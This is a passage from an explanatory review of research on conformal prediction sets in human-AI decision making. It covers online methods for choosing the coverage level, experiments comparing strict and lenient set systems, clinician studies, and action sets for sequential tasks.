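Counterfactual UCB1 had the lowest regret of all six, although nobody has proved a bound for it. Its advantage here is probably because it can concentrate on the α values that look best long before the others are ruled out. Successive elimination has to keep trying every α it hasn't ruled out, which adds a lot of regret when it can rule out so few.

The proof for successive elimination doesn't apply to UCB1 because it relies on choosing the median, where one answer settles about half of the open values. UCB1 may choose an α near either end of the range, where an answer may settle very few. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez name the difficulty of predicting how many values an answer will settle as one of the main obstacles to a proof.

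Counterfactual UCB1 also has the sampling problem. In the two-arm example, each time it shows the smaller set, it can only add failures to the larger set's record. The larger set therefore looks worse the more the smaller one is used, and the algorithm may never try it again. Counterfactual UCB1  's good results come from the photograph task, so a designer would need to check whether they hold on another task.

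The online method mentioned earlier that beat the model-based search was counterfactual UCB1. Successive elimination also beat it, but had not settled on a single α, so its figure is the average over all the values it had not yet eliminated. The comparison slightly favours the online methods because their results were measured on the same pictures they had learned from.

The model-based search uses only unaided answers, so no one has to work with a poor α while it learns. A comparison of final accuracy doesn't measure this advantage. A designer could combine the two approaches by starting the online search near the α found by the model-based search, although the experiment didn't test this.

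### Learning the true label

Counterfactual successive elimination needs the true label after each case, both to mark the expert's answer and to infer how other set sizes would have performed. If the algorithm received only whether the expert was right, a correct answer would still reveal the true label, but a wrong answer wouldn't show whether the set omitted that label or the expert overlooked it. If the set omitted it, smaller sets would have failed too, and if the expert overlooked it, larger sets would have failed. Unable to distinguish these cases, the algorithm could record a failure only for the α it had used.

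A middle case is "semi-bandit" feedback, which *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) defines as learning the true label only if it is in the set. The halving would still work. If the label stays hidden, neither the set shown nor any smaller set contains it, which settles about half of the open values. If the label is in the set, the algorithm learns it and can reason as before.

In medicine, even this much feedback may be hard to get. A biopsy can show what a skin lesion was, but the result takes time, and doctors don't order one for every patient. The delay is a problem because the algorithm needs the result of the first α in a pass to choose the second. A hospital that learned only from patients with biopsies would find the best α for suspicious lesions, which may not be the best for all lesions.

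If a system receives true labels only during development, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that the designer could instead maximize the chance of finding the best α, a problem known as best-arm identification. Standard successive elimination and UCB1 have guarantees for this, but the paper doesn't derive any for the counterfactual versions. If experts practise on old cases with known labels, their mistakes harm no patients, so regret matters less than the number of answers the designer has to pay for.

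The theorem also assumes that cases and experts' answers come from a fixed distribution. This fails if the mix of patients changes or if experts get better at using the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops this assumption and needs only semi-bandit feedback. It too treats each candidate set as an arm and uses the nesting of the sets to learn about several arms at once. But it aims to reach a target coverage, which depends on the sets alone. No expert chooses from them, so the method can't find the α with which experts are most accurate.

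## Do people do better when they cannot override the set?

In the largest experiment to compare the two designs, people did better when they could not override the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected the ImageNet16H answers mentioned in earlier sections partly to test whether a strict system is worth using even though nobody can give the right answer when the set omits it. In 2022, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had studied a lenient system, which lets people answer outside the set. In principle, a lenient system should do better because it never forces anyone into a mistake.

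### How the study collected its answers

The study used the 1,200 ImageNet16H photographs at noise level 110, at which people often but not always recognise the object. The classifier was VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2015 that the dataset's makers had fine-tuned on such pictures. On the 1,080 photographs outside the calibration set, the classifier was right 84.8% of the time and people alone 76.0%. The figure for people alone appears to come from questions that listed all 16 labels, so it was measured in the same way as the rest.

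Each picture has 16 possible conformal sets, from the classifier's top label alone to the full list, so there are 19,200 picture-set pairs in total. The researchers divided the pairs among 715 questionnaires and recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants gave 194,407 answers, or about 71 each and ten per pair. The study cost £7,150. At the advertised £9 an hour, that pays for at most 17 minutes per person, or about 15 seconds per answer.

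Gomez Rodriguez's 2023 talk, *Improving Decision Making with Machine Learning, Provably*, showed the question participants answered: "Which one of the following categories fits better the image below?" The strict system let participants choose only from the labels in the prediction set. The lenient system added an "Other" option that let them pick a label outside the set, although the instructions encouraged them to stay inside it.

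The two systems had separate consent forms, with different instructions and example questions, so each person probably used only one of them. However, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez don't report how they assigned people to the two systems, or how many of the 194,407 answers came from each. The groups may have differed in skill or care if, for example, the researchers recruited the lenient group at another time. Nothing in particular suggests a large difference, but only random assignment would rule one out.

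Nobody in the study used a system with one fixed α. The researchers calculated the accuracy at each α afterwards, from the answers people gave when shown the sets that α would have produced. This design lets one collection of answers serve all 120 values of α, but it is less suited to testing a lenient system, whose users need a sense of how often the sets are wrong. If the questionnaires mixed short and long sets, as seems likely, participants saw many long sets that almost always contained the right answer, alongside short ones that omitted it more often. They had a quarter of an hour with a mixture of systems, whereas a doctor who used one system for months could learn how far to trust it.

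### How accurate were the two systems?

The strict system gave higher accuracy than the lenient one at every competitive α. The paper shows this in a graph but doesn't state either system's accuracy at its best α or the size of the gap between them.

The graph's scale is marked from 0.750 to 0.875, and the next mark would be 0.900, so the best strict result must be below 0.900 and is probably close to 0.875. That would put participants more than ten points above people working alone and two or three points above the classifier, a small margin of complementarity.

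The lead over people alone is large enough to be reliable. The lead over the classifier is less certain, because with 1,080 pictures, chance could move the classifier's accuracy by about two points in either direction. The participants labelled the same pictures, which makes the comparison somewhat firmer than this suggests. The best α was also picked from 120 values after the answers were in, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. At most, the gain over the classifier would be about five points.

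The strict and lenient systems give the same results at both ends of the range of α. When α is zero, the set contains all 16 labels, so "Other" adds no options. When α is very large, most sets are empty, and both systems let participants choose from all the labels when the set is empty. Accuracy then falls back towards the 76.0% that people achieve alone.

These empty sets also change what is being compared, because they can turn the strict system into a deferral system. The classifier then labels the pictures it is confident about, and people label the rest from the full list. This happens once the threshold on the conformal score drops below 0.5. Two labels can't both have a classifier score above 0.5, so each set contains one label or none. The threshold can only drop that low when α is above roughly 0.15, because the classifier's top label is wrong for 15.2% of the pictures, and the true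 label's score is at most 0.5 for those pictures.

Much of the graph, which runs to α = 0.5, may therefore show whether people should be able to override a single confident label. It tests a forced choice among several labels only where α is low enough for the sets to contain more than one.

The strict system did better across the whole range of α, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring values of α produce the same set for most pictures, so the points on the graph reuse many of the same answers. If the strict group happened to be more careful, the strict system would look better at every α.

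### Why did the right to override do harm?

Whether "Other" helps depends on what the set contains:

| | Set contains the truth | Set omits the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Participant stays in the set | right or wrong, as in the strict system | wrong, as in the strict system |
| Participant picks "Other" | wrong, but might have been right in the strict system | right or wrong, but certainly wrong in the strict system |

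Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by comparing two counts from the lenient system. The first is the number of rescues, in which the set omitted the correct label but the participant chose it anyway. The text and caption describe the second as the number of answers in which the set contained the correct label but the participant answered incorrectly. The first count was smaller at every α. In his talk, Gomez Rodriguez called the two counts the advantage and the disadvantage of the lenient system.

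The rescues should be compared only with the extra failures that overriding causes, not with every failure where the set contains the truth. Suppose a picture shows a dog, the set is {cat, dog} and the participant picks "cat". The participant could make the same mistake in a strict system, so the right to override didn't cause it.

The formula in the graph's legend describes the count better than the wording does. It includes only participants who chose an answer outside a set that contained the correct one, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the count the same way in the notes to their published code. Participants can't make this mistake in a strict system, because it only accepts answers from the set.

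But this count can still overstate the harm of allowing overrides, because some people who left a set containing the correct label would have chosen a wrong label inside it. As an invented example, suppose that in 1,000 answers, people leave a set containing the correct label 60 times and choose the correct label from outside a set that lacks it 50 times. Allowing overrides appears to do harm, because 60 is more than 50. But if people would have been right in only 40 of those 60 cases when restricted to the set, allowing overrides gains 50 correct answers and loses 40.

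When a set contains only the correct label, anyone forced to choose from it will be right, so each person who overrides it loses a correct answer. The researchers' explanation therefore holds exactly for the larger values of α, where the strict system works by making people defer to the classifier. For smaller values, where people choose among several labels, the counts alone don't show that overriding did more harm than good.

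The accuracy figures partly fill this gap. People were also more accurate with the strict system at those smaller values, so if the two groups were comparable, the lenient system must have led people to lose more correct answers than they gained. Not all of those losses need have come from people leaving the set, since the "Other" option may also have made them less accurate when they stayed inside it, for example by taking up time and attention in a task that allowed about 15 seconds per answer.

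### Could the public data settle it?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez published the answers from their study, which can probably show how much accuracy people gain and lose, on average, when they can override the set. The questionnaires covered every pair of picture and set for both the strict system, which doesn't allow overrides, and the lenient system, which does. Anyone could therefore compare the two systems separately for sets that contain the truth and sets that omit it. When the set contains the truth, the difference in accuracy is the total loss from allowing overrides, including any effect on people who stayed in the set. When the set omits the truth, accuracy in the strict system is zero, so accuracy in the lenient system is the total gain.

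According to the notes, the published scripts compute each system's overall accuracy and the two counts described above, but they don't appear to separate accuracy in this way. Even the separated figures would show only how groups of people did, not which individuals would have been right under the other system.

The data should also show how many answers the lenient system received, which is needed to interpret the counts. The paper's graph of these counts is marked up to 300. If lenient participants gave one answer for each pair, there would be 1,080 answers at each α, and 300 departures from good sets would mean that people made this mistake in 28% of cases and were overriding the system habitually. If they gave five answers for each pair, the rate would be under 6%, which would mean that they rarely overrode the system but still lost more than they gained by doing so.

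### How much could overriding have gained?

The task itself left little room for the lenient system to win. Every non-empty set contains the classifier's top label, so a set can omit the truth only if that label is wrong. This was true of 15.2% of the pictures, or about 164 out of 1,080. On the other 916, nobody could gain anything by leaving the set, whatever the value of α. (Empty sets don't matter here, because participants could choose any label in both systems.)

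The rule in the section on forced choice implies that overriding helps only if the share of correct answers people give when the set omits the truth is at least 916/164, or 5.6, times the share they lose when the set contains it. If people lost 5% of the correct answers they would have given from sets that contain the truth, they would have to answer correctly 28% of the time when the set omits it. The required ratio is higher for smaller α, because fewer sets omit the truth. It doesn't fall below 5.6 for larger α either, as long as the classifier is right more often when it's more confident.

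The pictures where overriding the set could have corrected an error were also the ones the classifier had misclassified. Some of them must have been hard for people as well, since the noise obscured the same details for both.

A newer classifier would probably make the lenient system look worse on this task. If the classifier were right 95% of the time, sets could omit the true label in at most 5% of cases, and the required ratio would be at least 19. But people would also have less to contribute in a strict system, where they added perhaps two or three points with VGG-19. If they recognised the pictures no better than they do now, they might not improve on a 95% classifier at any α.

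### Would the result hold for doctors?

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their evidence is limited to a single task with one dataset, and they call for studies with trained professionals such as doctors. They add that such studies would be expensive, since theirs cost over £7,000 without any professionals.

The most important difference is probably what the expert knows. The participants saw only the noisy photograph that the classifier was given. They could recognise things in it that the classifier missed, but they had no other information about the case. A dermatologist may know that a patient has just returned from a country where a certain skin infection is common, while the classifier has only the picture of the rash. Hullman and colleagues note that people commonly expect experts to bring knowledge that the model lacks, and ask how designers should account for this when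 they build prediction sets.

Such knowledge could reverse the result. Suppose that α is 0.05 and that outside information lets doctors make the correct diagnosis in half of the cases in which the set omits it. Overriding would then improve their accuracy as long as they lost fewer than 2.6% of the correct answers they would have given from sets that contained the true diagnosis. Experiments with noisy pictures of boats and bicycles can't show whether doctors would meet this condition. It isn't easy to meet, because people who have outside information may also overrate it, and the same travel history could lead a doctor away from an ordinary diagnosis that was in the set.

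The pictures in the study also came from a single source, so the sets contained the correct label about as often as they were calibrated to. Overrides are more useful when the sets miss the correct label more often, as may happen at a hospital with different patients, and they may be the only way staff would notice the problem. An experiment in which the system works as designed can't measure this benefit.

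The "Other" button is only one way to build a lenient system. Picking a label outside the set took an extra step, and participants paid by the hour had little reason to deliberate over it. The effort may have discouraged useful overrides as well as careless ones, so it isn't clear whether an easier override would have narrowed or widened the gap. The button also made labels outside the set less prominent, so someone who didn't already have "bear" in mind had little reason to look for it.

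Babbar, Bhatt and Weller's system shortens its sets by passing some cases entirely to the human. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also left this step out of their study and said they saw no reason why it would change their conclusions. That is plausible, because the step can be added to a strict system as well.

### What have later researchers done with the result?

De Toni and colleagues reused the existing answers to check their model of how people choose, and Straitouri and colleagues reused them to measure real accuracy in their work on counterfactual harm. Neither project tested strict and lenient systems on new participants.

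*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), which proposes a way to divide cases among several experts, states without qualification that strict systems outperform lenient ones. It attributes this finding to the earlier paper by Straitouri and colleagues, in which all the experts were simulated. The evidence from real people comes from the later study, which tested only one task and did not report its method of assignment.

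In *Should I stay or should I show?*, the closest thing to a reanalysis, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) studied a different question, which is when to show people any help at all. They combined answers that people had given to these pictures with and without prediction sets, which came from two separate studies, and used such data to train a policy. For each case, the policy estimates how likely people are to make a mistake with the help and without it, and shows the help only if the estimate is lower with it. On benchmark data, this did better than always or never helping. The result suggests that the strict and lenient systems, which always showed the set, may have shown it in some cases where people would have done better without it.

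Giacchetta and colleagues also ran two experiments in which either the policy or the participants decided when to reveal a model's prediction. The policy did at least as well as the participants' choices. But people seemed to follow predictions less when shown them automatically than when they had asked for them. The lenient group in the ImageNet16H study saw sets without asking for them, which may be one reason some of them chose answers outside sets that contained the right one. A lenient system that showed the set only on request might reduce these errors, though neither study tested one.

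## What happens when people are free to ignore the set?

Participants in the ImageNet16H experiment did worse when they could override the set. An optional set may still be better than what a hospital would otherwise offer its doctors, such as no help, a single recommended label, or a list of fixed length. Three experiments with crowdworkers compared optional sets with one or more of these alternatives. In a few other studies, clinicians saw lists of options, though not all of the lists were conformal.

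### Sets against a single label

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, showed 30 people the same 18 small photographs from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Half saw the classifier's top label beside each photograph, and the other half saw a conformal set with α = 0.1. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but the people with sets found the help more useful (6.9 out of 10, against 5.4) and trusted the model more (8.0 against 5.9).

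The photographs should have favoured the sets, because Babbar and colleagues chose them so that the top label was wrong for six of the 18, while every set contained the correct label. Accuracy still didn't improve, but with only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about seven percentage points in either direction. The researchers write in their abstract that sets improve team performance over the top label alone, but their accuracy figures don't support this.

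Their second experiment shows how heavily people relied on the sets. Thirty participants saw sets for 15 other photographs, and 12 of these sets contained the correct label. On those 12, participants chose the correct label 81% of the time and a wrong label from the set 19% of the time, so practically nobody chose a label outside the set. For the other three photographs, the researchers deliberately picked sets that omitted the correct label. One photograph showed a forest, and its set was {willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard}. On these three, participants chose a wrong label from the set 93% of the time.

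Another 30 people tested a system that withholds doubtful sets, so they saw no set for these three photographs. Judging from the accuracy figures, they answered roughly a quarter to a third correctly, while the group that saw sets answered at most 7% correctly. Three photographs are too few to generalise from, but here the freedom to ignore a bad set hardly helped, because people rarely used it.

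### Sets against lists of a fixed length

Cresswell and colleagues ran a preregistered trial, publishing their plan before they collected data. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and, within each task, to no help, the classifier's three highest-scoring labels, or a conformal set, with 50 people in each of the nine groups. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (20 classes), pick the emotion in a Reddit comment (ten classes), and decide what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to, such as a company or a sports team (20 classes). Everyone could choose any label and saw the correct answer after each response.

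The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to contain the correct label about as often as the three-label lists did, and told participants this rate. Neither display showed the classifier's scores or its ranking of the labels. The gains in the table are in standard deviations of participants' accuracy (Cohen's d).

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's top label is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
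| Three-label list contains the truth | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Conformal set contains the truth | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of the conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Gain from three labels over no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gain from conformal sets over three labels | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

People given conformal sets were more accurate on every task than people given three-label lists, even though the three-label lists contained the correct label slightly more often. This is the best evidence that an optional conformal set helps more than an ordinary shortlist. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-label lists. The effect sizes imply that accuracy without help was about 50%.

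But the classifier alone would have scored 67.2% on that task, and it would also have beaten every group on the names task. People with sets beat the classifier only on the photographs, where even people without help beat it. So the trial found complementarity on one task out of three. It also had no group that saw a single recommended label, so it can't show whether sets are better than the usual form of advice.

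### Familiar and distorted photographs

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* did include such a group. Zhang and colleagues compared no help, one label, ten labels and conformal sets, with about 150 people in each group. Each person labelled 16 photographs from 1,000 categories and could search for labels that weren't displayed. Four of the photographs were like those the classifier had learned from, and the researchers distorted the other 12. The one-label and ten-label displays included the classifier's softmax scores. The conformal sets had no scores but listed the labels in order of the classifier's confidence.

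Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with sets. These similar averages conceal large differences between types of photograph:

| Photographs | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, distorted | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, undistorted, sets of about 8 labels | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, distorted, sets of about 30 labels | 17% | 36% | 45% |
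| Hard, distorted, sets of about 91 labels | 41% | 30% | 51% |

"Easy" here means easy for the classifier, whose top label was right for every easy photograph. Someone shown one label only had to accept it, while someone shown a set had to find it among an average of 17 labels. On the hard distorted photographs, the top label was almost always wrong, and people shown only that label did worse than people with no help (17% against 24% in the third row, 41% against 52% in the last). The sets contained the right label for nine in ten of these photographs, and people shown sets did better than people with no help in the third row but not in the last.

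The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of photographs, which the researchers chose. If most of the photographs had been easy, a single label would probably have ranked first. The selection also favoured the sets a little, because their coverage on distorted photographs was usually closer to 80%.

Hullman and colleagues (Hullman also worked on the photograph study) put the sets' biggest advantage over the other displays at only four percentage points. That matches the average over all the distorted photographs, where losses on the easy ones cancel much of the gain on the hard ones. On the hard ones alone, sets beat ten labels by nine and 21 points.

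### Several options, or a list that varies in length?

People could benefit from a conformal set simply because it shows them several options. The three-label lists in Cresswell and colleagues' trial also did this, and people who saw them did better than people with no help on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, the lists produced more than half of the gain that conformal sets did, so the rest must come from something fixed lists lack.

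Cresswell and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Conformal sets were shorter on average, and their varying length showed people how uncertain the classifier was. The trial can't separate these effects, because varying the length lets the sets be shorter on average without losing coverage.

Other results from the trial suggest that it matters a lot how short the sets are. The sets improved people's accuracy most when they contained only one label. The researchers also repeated the photograph task with a weaker classifier, whose top label was right 61% of the time instead of 83%. Switching to the stronger classifier greatly increased people's accuracy with conformal sets but not with three-label lists, although coverage rose by about the same amount for both. The stronger classifier produced many more one-label conformal sets, while the lists had three labels however confident the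 classifier was.

Much of the benefit may therefore come from recommending one label when the classifier is confident. If so, a system that showed its top label in confident cases and nothing otherwise might do nearly as well. None of the three experiments tested this.

The coverage guarantee also doesn't control how often one-label sets are right, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* points out. These sets are often more accurate than others, but only because the classifier's scores happen to separate easy cases from hard ones. The scores did this well for the undistorted photographs in Zhang and colleagues' study, where sets with at most one label contained the true label 96% of the time.

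On the hard distorted photographs, the sets had a different advantage over a fixed list because they got longer. A fixed list of ten labels included the correct label for only 60% of the photographs in the table's third row and 20% in its last, against 90% for the sets. A fixed list of 91 labels would have included it often enough, but nobody would want to read that many labels for a clear photograph. So varying the length can help by shortening the list when the classifier is sure and lengthening it when it isn't. The trial with three-label lists mostly shows the first benefit, and the distorted photographs show the second.

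### How often do people leave the set?

Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' trial chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as they had been led to expect the truth to be there:

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate that participants saw | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Chose from the conformal set | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| Chose from the three-label list | 97% | 94% | 99% |

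The match also held for the weaker classifier, whose sets contained the correct label only about 80% of the time. People relied on the three-label lists slightly more than the stated rate warranted, so Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying the length may help people see when they can trust a set.

But even if people answer outside the set as often as the set omits the truth, that doesn't show they are overriding the right sets. Suppose they answered outside 80 of 1,000 sets on the emotion task, chosen at random. About 73 of those sets would contain the truth and only seven would omit it, so overriding would do harm even though the rates matched.

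Most errors on this task came from choosing a wrong label inside the set. Participants chose from the set in 92% of cases but were right in only 59%, so at least 33% of all their answers were wrong labels from the set. Requiring them to choose from the set could have changed at most 8% of answers. A strict system can't improve accuracy much when the sets are hard to choose from, as these were.

The photograph study found similar behaviour. Among people shown sets, 90% never chose an answer outside the set on the four undistorted photographs, and 48% never did on the 12 distorted ones. The second figure is lower partly because people had three times as many chances to leave the set. If everyone had the same chance of leaving each time, these figures would mean that people left about 3% of the sets for undistorted photographs and 6% for distorted ones. People shown a single label rejected it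 much more readily. Only 39% accepted it for all four undistorted photographs, and 3% for all 12 distorted ones. This fits the earlier point that people have less reason to leave a set than to reject a single label.

Optional sets seem to constrain people quite strongly. The three bad sets in Babbar and colleagues' second experiment are the extreme case. An important difference is that Cresswell and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every response, so they could learn how often the sets failed.

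### Speed and trust

Shortlists don't reliably save time, since reading them takes time too. Cresswell and colleagues found that people were clearly faster on the names task with conformal sets than with either no help or three labels. They found no significant differences on the other tasks, and on the emotion task the group without help was the fastest on average. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people took slightly longer with ten labels or a set than with one label or no help.

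The evidence on trust is mixed too. Participants in Babbar and colleagues' study trusted the model much more when it gave sets instead of a single label. This was reasonable, because the single label was wrong for a third of the photographs they saw, while the sets always contained the correct label.

Zhang and colleagues asked people how much of their earnings they would pay to keep their display for another 16 photographs. The average offers differed little, at $1.84 for ten labels, $1.78 for sets and $1.70 for one label. Participants with sets had earned about $0.98 more than the group without help, so they offered nearly twice what the sets were worth to them. People in the other groups offered too much by a similar amount.

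### What happened when clinicians saw several options?

In the most relevant study of professionals, *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 62 cardiologists to interpret electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. One group received a single suggested diagnosis for each case and the other received a set. The group that received sets was more accurate, particularly on complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience (d = 0.67). Explaining the advice in words improved accuracy further.

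This conflicts with Babbar and colleagues' finding of no difference, but their study was much smaller. Sets may also be more useful for electrocardiograms than for pictures of oranges and pears, because heart conditions produce overlapping signs, and a cardiologist may know how to tell the conditions apart once they are named. However, Folgado and colleagues ran a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which researchers secretly supply the advice and participants respond as if it came from a working system. The result is therefore evidence for presenting several options to cardiologists, but weaker evidence of how they would cope with the errors and overly long lists of a real conformal predictor.

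Jain and colleagues (2021) studied non-conformal lists of likely skin conditions. In their study, 20 primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners diagnosed cases from photographs and patient histories. With the lists, the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 48% to 58%, and the nurse practitioners' rose from 46% to 58%. The study compared the lists only with no help, so it doesn't show that several suggestions are better than one.

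The amount of work the system does for the expert also seems to matter. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) watched 18 clinicians annotate medical notes, the task that Straitouri and colleagues used to motivate shortlists. The system sometimes recommended labels and sometimes filled in whole annotations in advance.

The clinicians generally learned when to rely on the system. But when the system had already filled in the annotations, they accepted some that they should have rejected and added fewer of their own. A set with several labels has an advantage because the expert still has to choose. A one-label set is closer to a pre-filled annotation, and experts may stop checking it.

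It may also matter whether clinicians see the advice before or after they form an opinion. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 39% of people with sets said they started from the set, and 23% said they started from their own guess and then checked it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with a customised chatbot, compared these two orders for clinicians making diagnoses. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than a control group when they saw the AI's opinion first and 6.8 points higher when they saw it second, but the difference wasn't significant. The chatbot didn't produce prediction sets, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives no reason to hide a set until the doctor has committed to an answer.

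A conformal set can also include classes that a specialist finds implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for abnormal cervical cells with the labels several experts had given the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes the experts considered unlikely. A doctor who sees an implausible diagnosis in the set may waste time on it or stop taking the set seriously.

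### How should someone with private knowledge use a set?

The crowdworkers saw only what the classifier saw. Experts often know more, and that is when a hospital would most want them to be free to choose an answer outside the set. Hullman and colleagues argue that a coverage guarantee is no guide to how such an expert should combine the set with what they already know.

For example, suppose the travel history makes the dermatologist from the previous section 80% sure that her patient has a tropical infection, but the system, which has 95% coverage, returns {eczema, psoriasis}. To update her estimate, she needs to know how often the system returns this set for patients with the infection and how often it does so for patients with eczema or psoriasis. Suppose it returns this set for half of the patients with eczema or psoriasis.

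- If it also does so for 5% of patients with the infection, the probability of the infection falls to (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 29%. She should give up her diagnosis.
- If it does so for 20% of patients with the infection, the probability is (0.8 × 0.20) / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 62%. She should keep it.

This assumes that among patients with the same condition, travel history is unrelated to what the photograph shows. Both cases are compatible with 95% coverage, so the dermatologist can't tell from the coverage alone whether to believe the set. If only one patient in a hundred has the infection, missing a fifth of those patients adds just 0.2 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

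Even someone without private knowledge faces a version of this problem. Hullman and colleagues consider three conditions, A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a system that returns the set {B, C}. One person might treat B and C as equally likely. Another might keep the prior odds of two to one for B over C and assume the 95% coverage rate applies to this particular set, which gives B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. Someone who knew how often each condition was true when the system returned exactly {B, C} might reach a different answer again. A person who knows only the set and the coverage rate has no single best procedure for being right as often as possible.

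The experiments may have encouraged the second approach. Participants in the emotion task read that "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" the labels shown, and Babbar and colleagues told theirs that the classifier was 90% sure. Both statements apply the coverage rate to a single case, the mistake described in the first section. Kladny and colleagues worry that the guarantee may also lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets calibrated on too few cases.

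Showing probabilities is better than showing sets if the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated and the expert knows nothing extra, because the expert can then weigh each possible mistake by its probability and severity. But Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities, like sets, can mislead when the expert knows something the classifier doesn't. A figure of 10% that is correct for all patients with a similar photograph may be badly wrong for those who have just come back from the tropics. So part of their objection to sets applies to any advice that leaves out what the expert knows.

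### Replies to the critique

One reply is that a cautious person, at least, has a best way to use a set. Hullman and colleagues themselves describe a result by Kiyani and colleagues (2025) for someone who has only the set and wants the best guarantee against bad outcomes. If α is at most one half, this person should treat every label in the set as possible and pick the action whose worst result is least bad. A doctor who sees {psoriasis, melanoma} should refer the patient to a specialist, because an unnecessary referral is a smaller mistake than an untreated melanoma.

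This rule works when some mistakes are worse than others. It doesn't help in the experiments described above, where every wrong label counted equally. If the set contains two or more labels, the worst result of choosing any of them is being wrong, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. It also doesn't take the expert's private knowledge into account.

Researchers have since developed the idea. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) studies how to turn a coverage guarantee into the best decision and how to build sets for that purpose. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers decisions that affect the outcome, such as the choice between two treatments. The system then needs a separate set of likely outcomes for each treatment. The paper describes planning for the worst outcome in each set as a natural instinct that still needs justification,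 and examines what guarantee the sets would have to satisfy to justify it.

Another proposal, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), deals directly with private knowledge. The human first states their own set of possible answers, and an algorithm combines it with the AI's information to produce a joint set. The dermatologist could list the tropical infection before the system responded, so her knowledge would count towards the result. The method includes safeguards against making the human's set worse. Someone must still choose from the joint set, and experts must write down their options for every case, which takes time.

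A more practical reply is that people don't need a theory of how to use sets if they do better with them. Hullman and colleagues accept that people may not use a signal ideally even when there is a theory of how to, and that the ambiguity about how to use sets isn't necessarily a reason to avoid them. The search for the best α in earlier sections is practical in the same way, since it compares values of α by how often experts end up right. In a strict system, the dermatologist doesn't have to weigh her knowledge against the coverage rate, because she can use that knowledge only to choose between eczema and psoriasis. The drawback is that she can't diagnose the infection.

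But Hullman and colleagues warn against treating people as a black box and searching only for the coverage level at which they perform best. A level that suits one group may not suit another, and a designer who doesn't know why a level worked can't tell when it will stop working. The researchers recommend identifying possible strategies, such as checking a guess one already has or picking from the list, and comparing people's answers with those each strategy would produce. To study private knowledge, an experiment would also have to give participants information that the classifier lacks and vary how reliable that information is.

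## Does limiting choices also work over a sequence of decisions?

In the tasks described so far, a wrong label for one photograph had no effect on the next. In a sequence, each choice changes the situation for the next one. For example, a doctor who changes a patient's drug today affects the patient's condition next month. Mistakes also accumulate. Someone with a 5% chance of making a serious mistake at each step will make at least one in 64% of 20-step tasks. Removing the worst options at every step could prevent many of these mistakes. But if the restriction also removes the right action, the person may not be able to repair the damage in later steps.

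In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri and colleagues had an AI agent limit people's choices in a game about fighting a wildfire. People did much better with limited choices than on their own, and slightly better than the agent itself.

### How the action set works

An action set is the list of actions open to the person at one step. To build it, the system uses an AI agent that has already learned the task and gives each possible action a score. The system rescales the scores at every step so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always allows the best action, and it allows any other action for which

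scaled score + W ≥ 1 − ε

The designer chooses ε, a number between 0 and 1. W is a small random boost that the system draws afresh at each step.

Suppose four forest tiles are on fire and the player can put out one of them. The agent scores them 1.00, 0.93, 0.85 and 0. Without the boost, the player can choose only the first tile at ε = 0, the first two at ε = 0.1, the first three at ε = 0.2 and all four at ε = 1. So raising ε gives people more agency, which is the opposite of the effect of raising α.

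The rescaling makes ε a share of the gap between the best and worst actions at that step, not a fixed amount of reward. If one action would be a disaster and the rest are reasonable, the reasonable ones score close to 1, so even a small ε admits them. If all the actions are about equally good, the rescaling magnifies small differences, and the system may exclude actions that would do no harm.

Action sets aren't conformal. The system has no calibration set and no coverage guarantee, so nothing controls how often the actions it allows include the best one. In many sequential tasks, nobody could label the best action even afterwards, because it depends on what the person does next.

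A guarantee is possible if someone can say which action was correct at each step. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) describes a robot that builds a conformal set of actions at each step, acts if the set contains one action, and otherwise asks a human. Coverage at each step wouldn't be enough, because with 99% coverage and independent misses, all 50 sets in a 50-step task would contain the correct action only 61% of the time. The method therefore treats the whole sequence as one case and uses the lowest score that a correct action received at any step, so the guarantee covers all the steps together.

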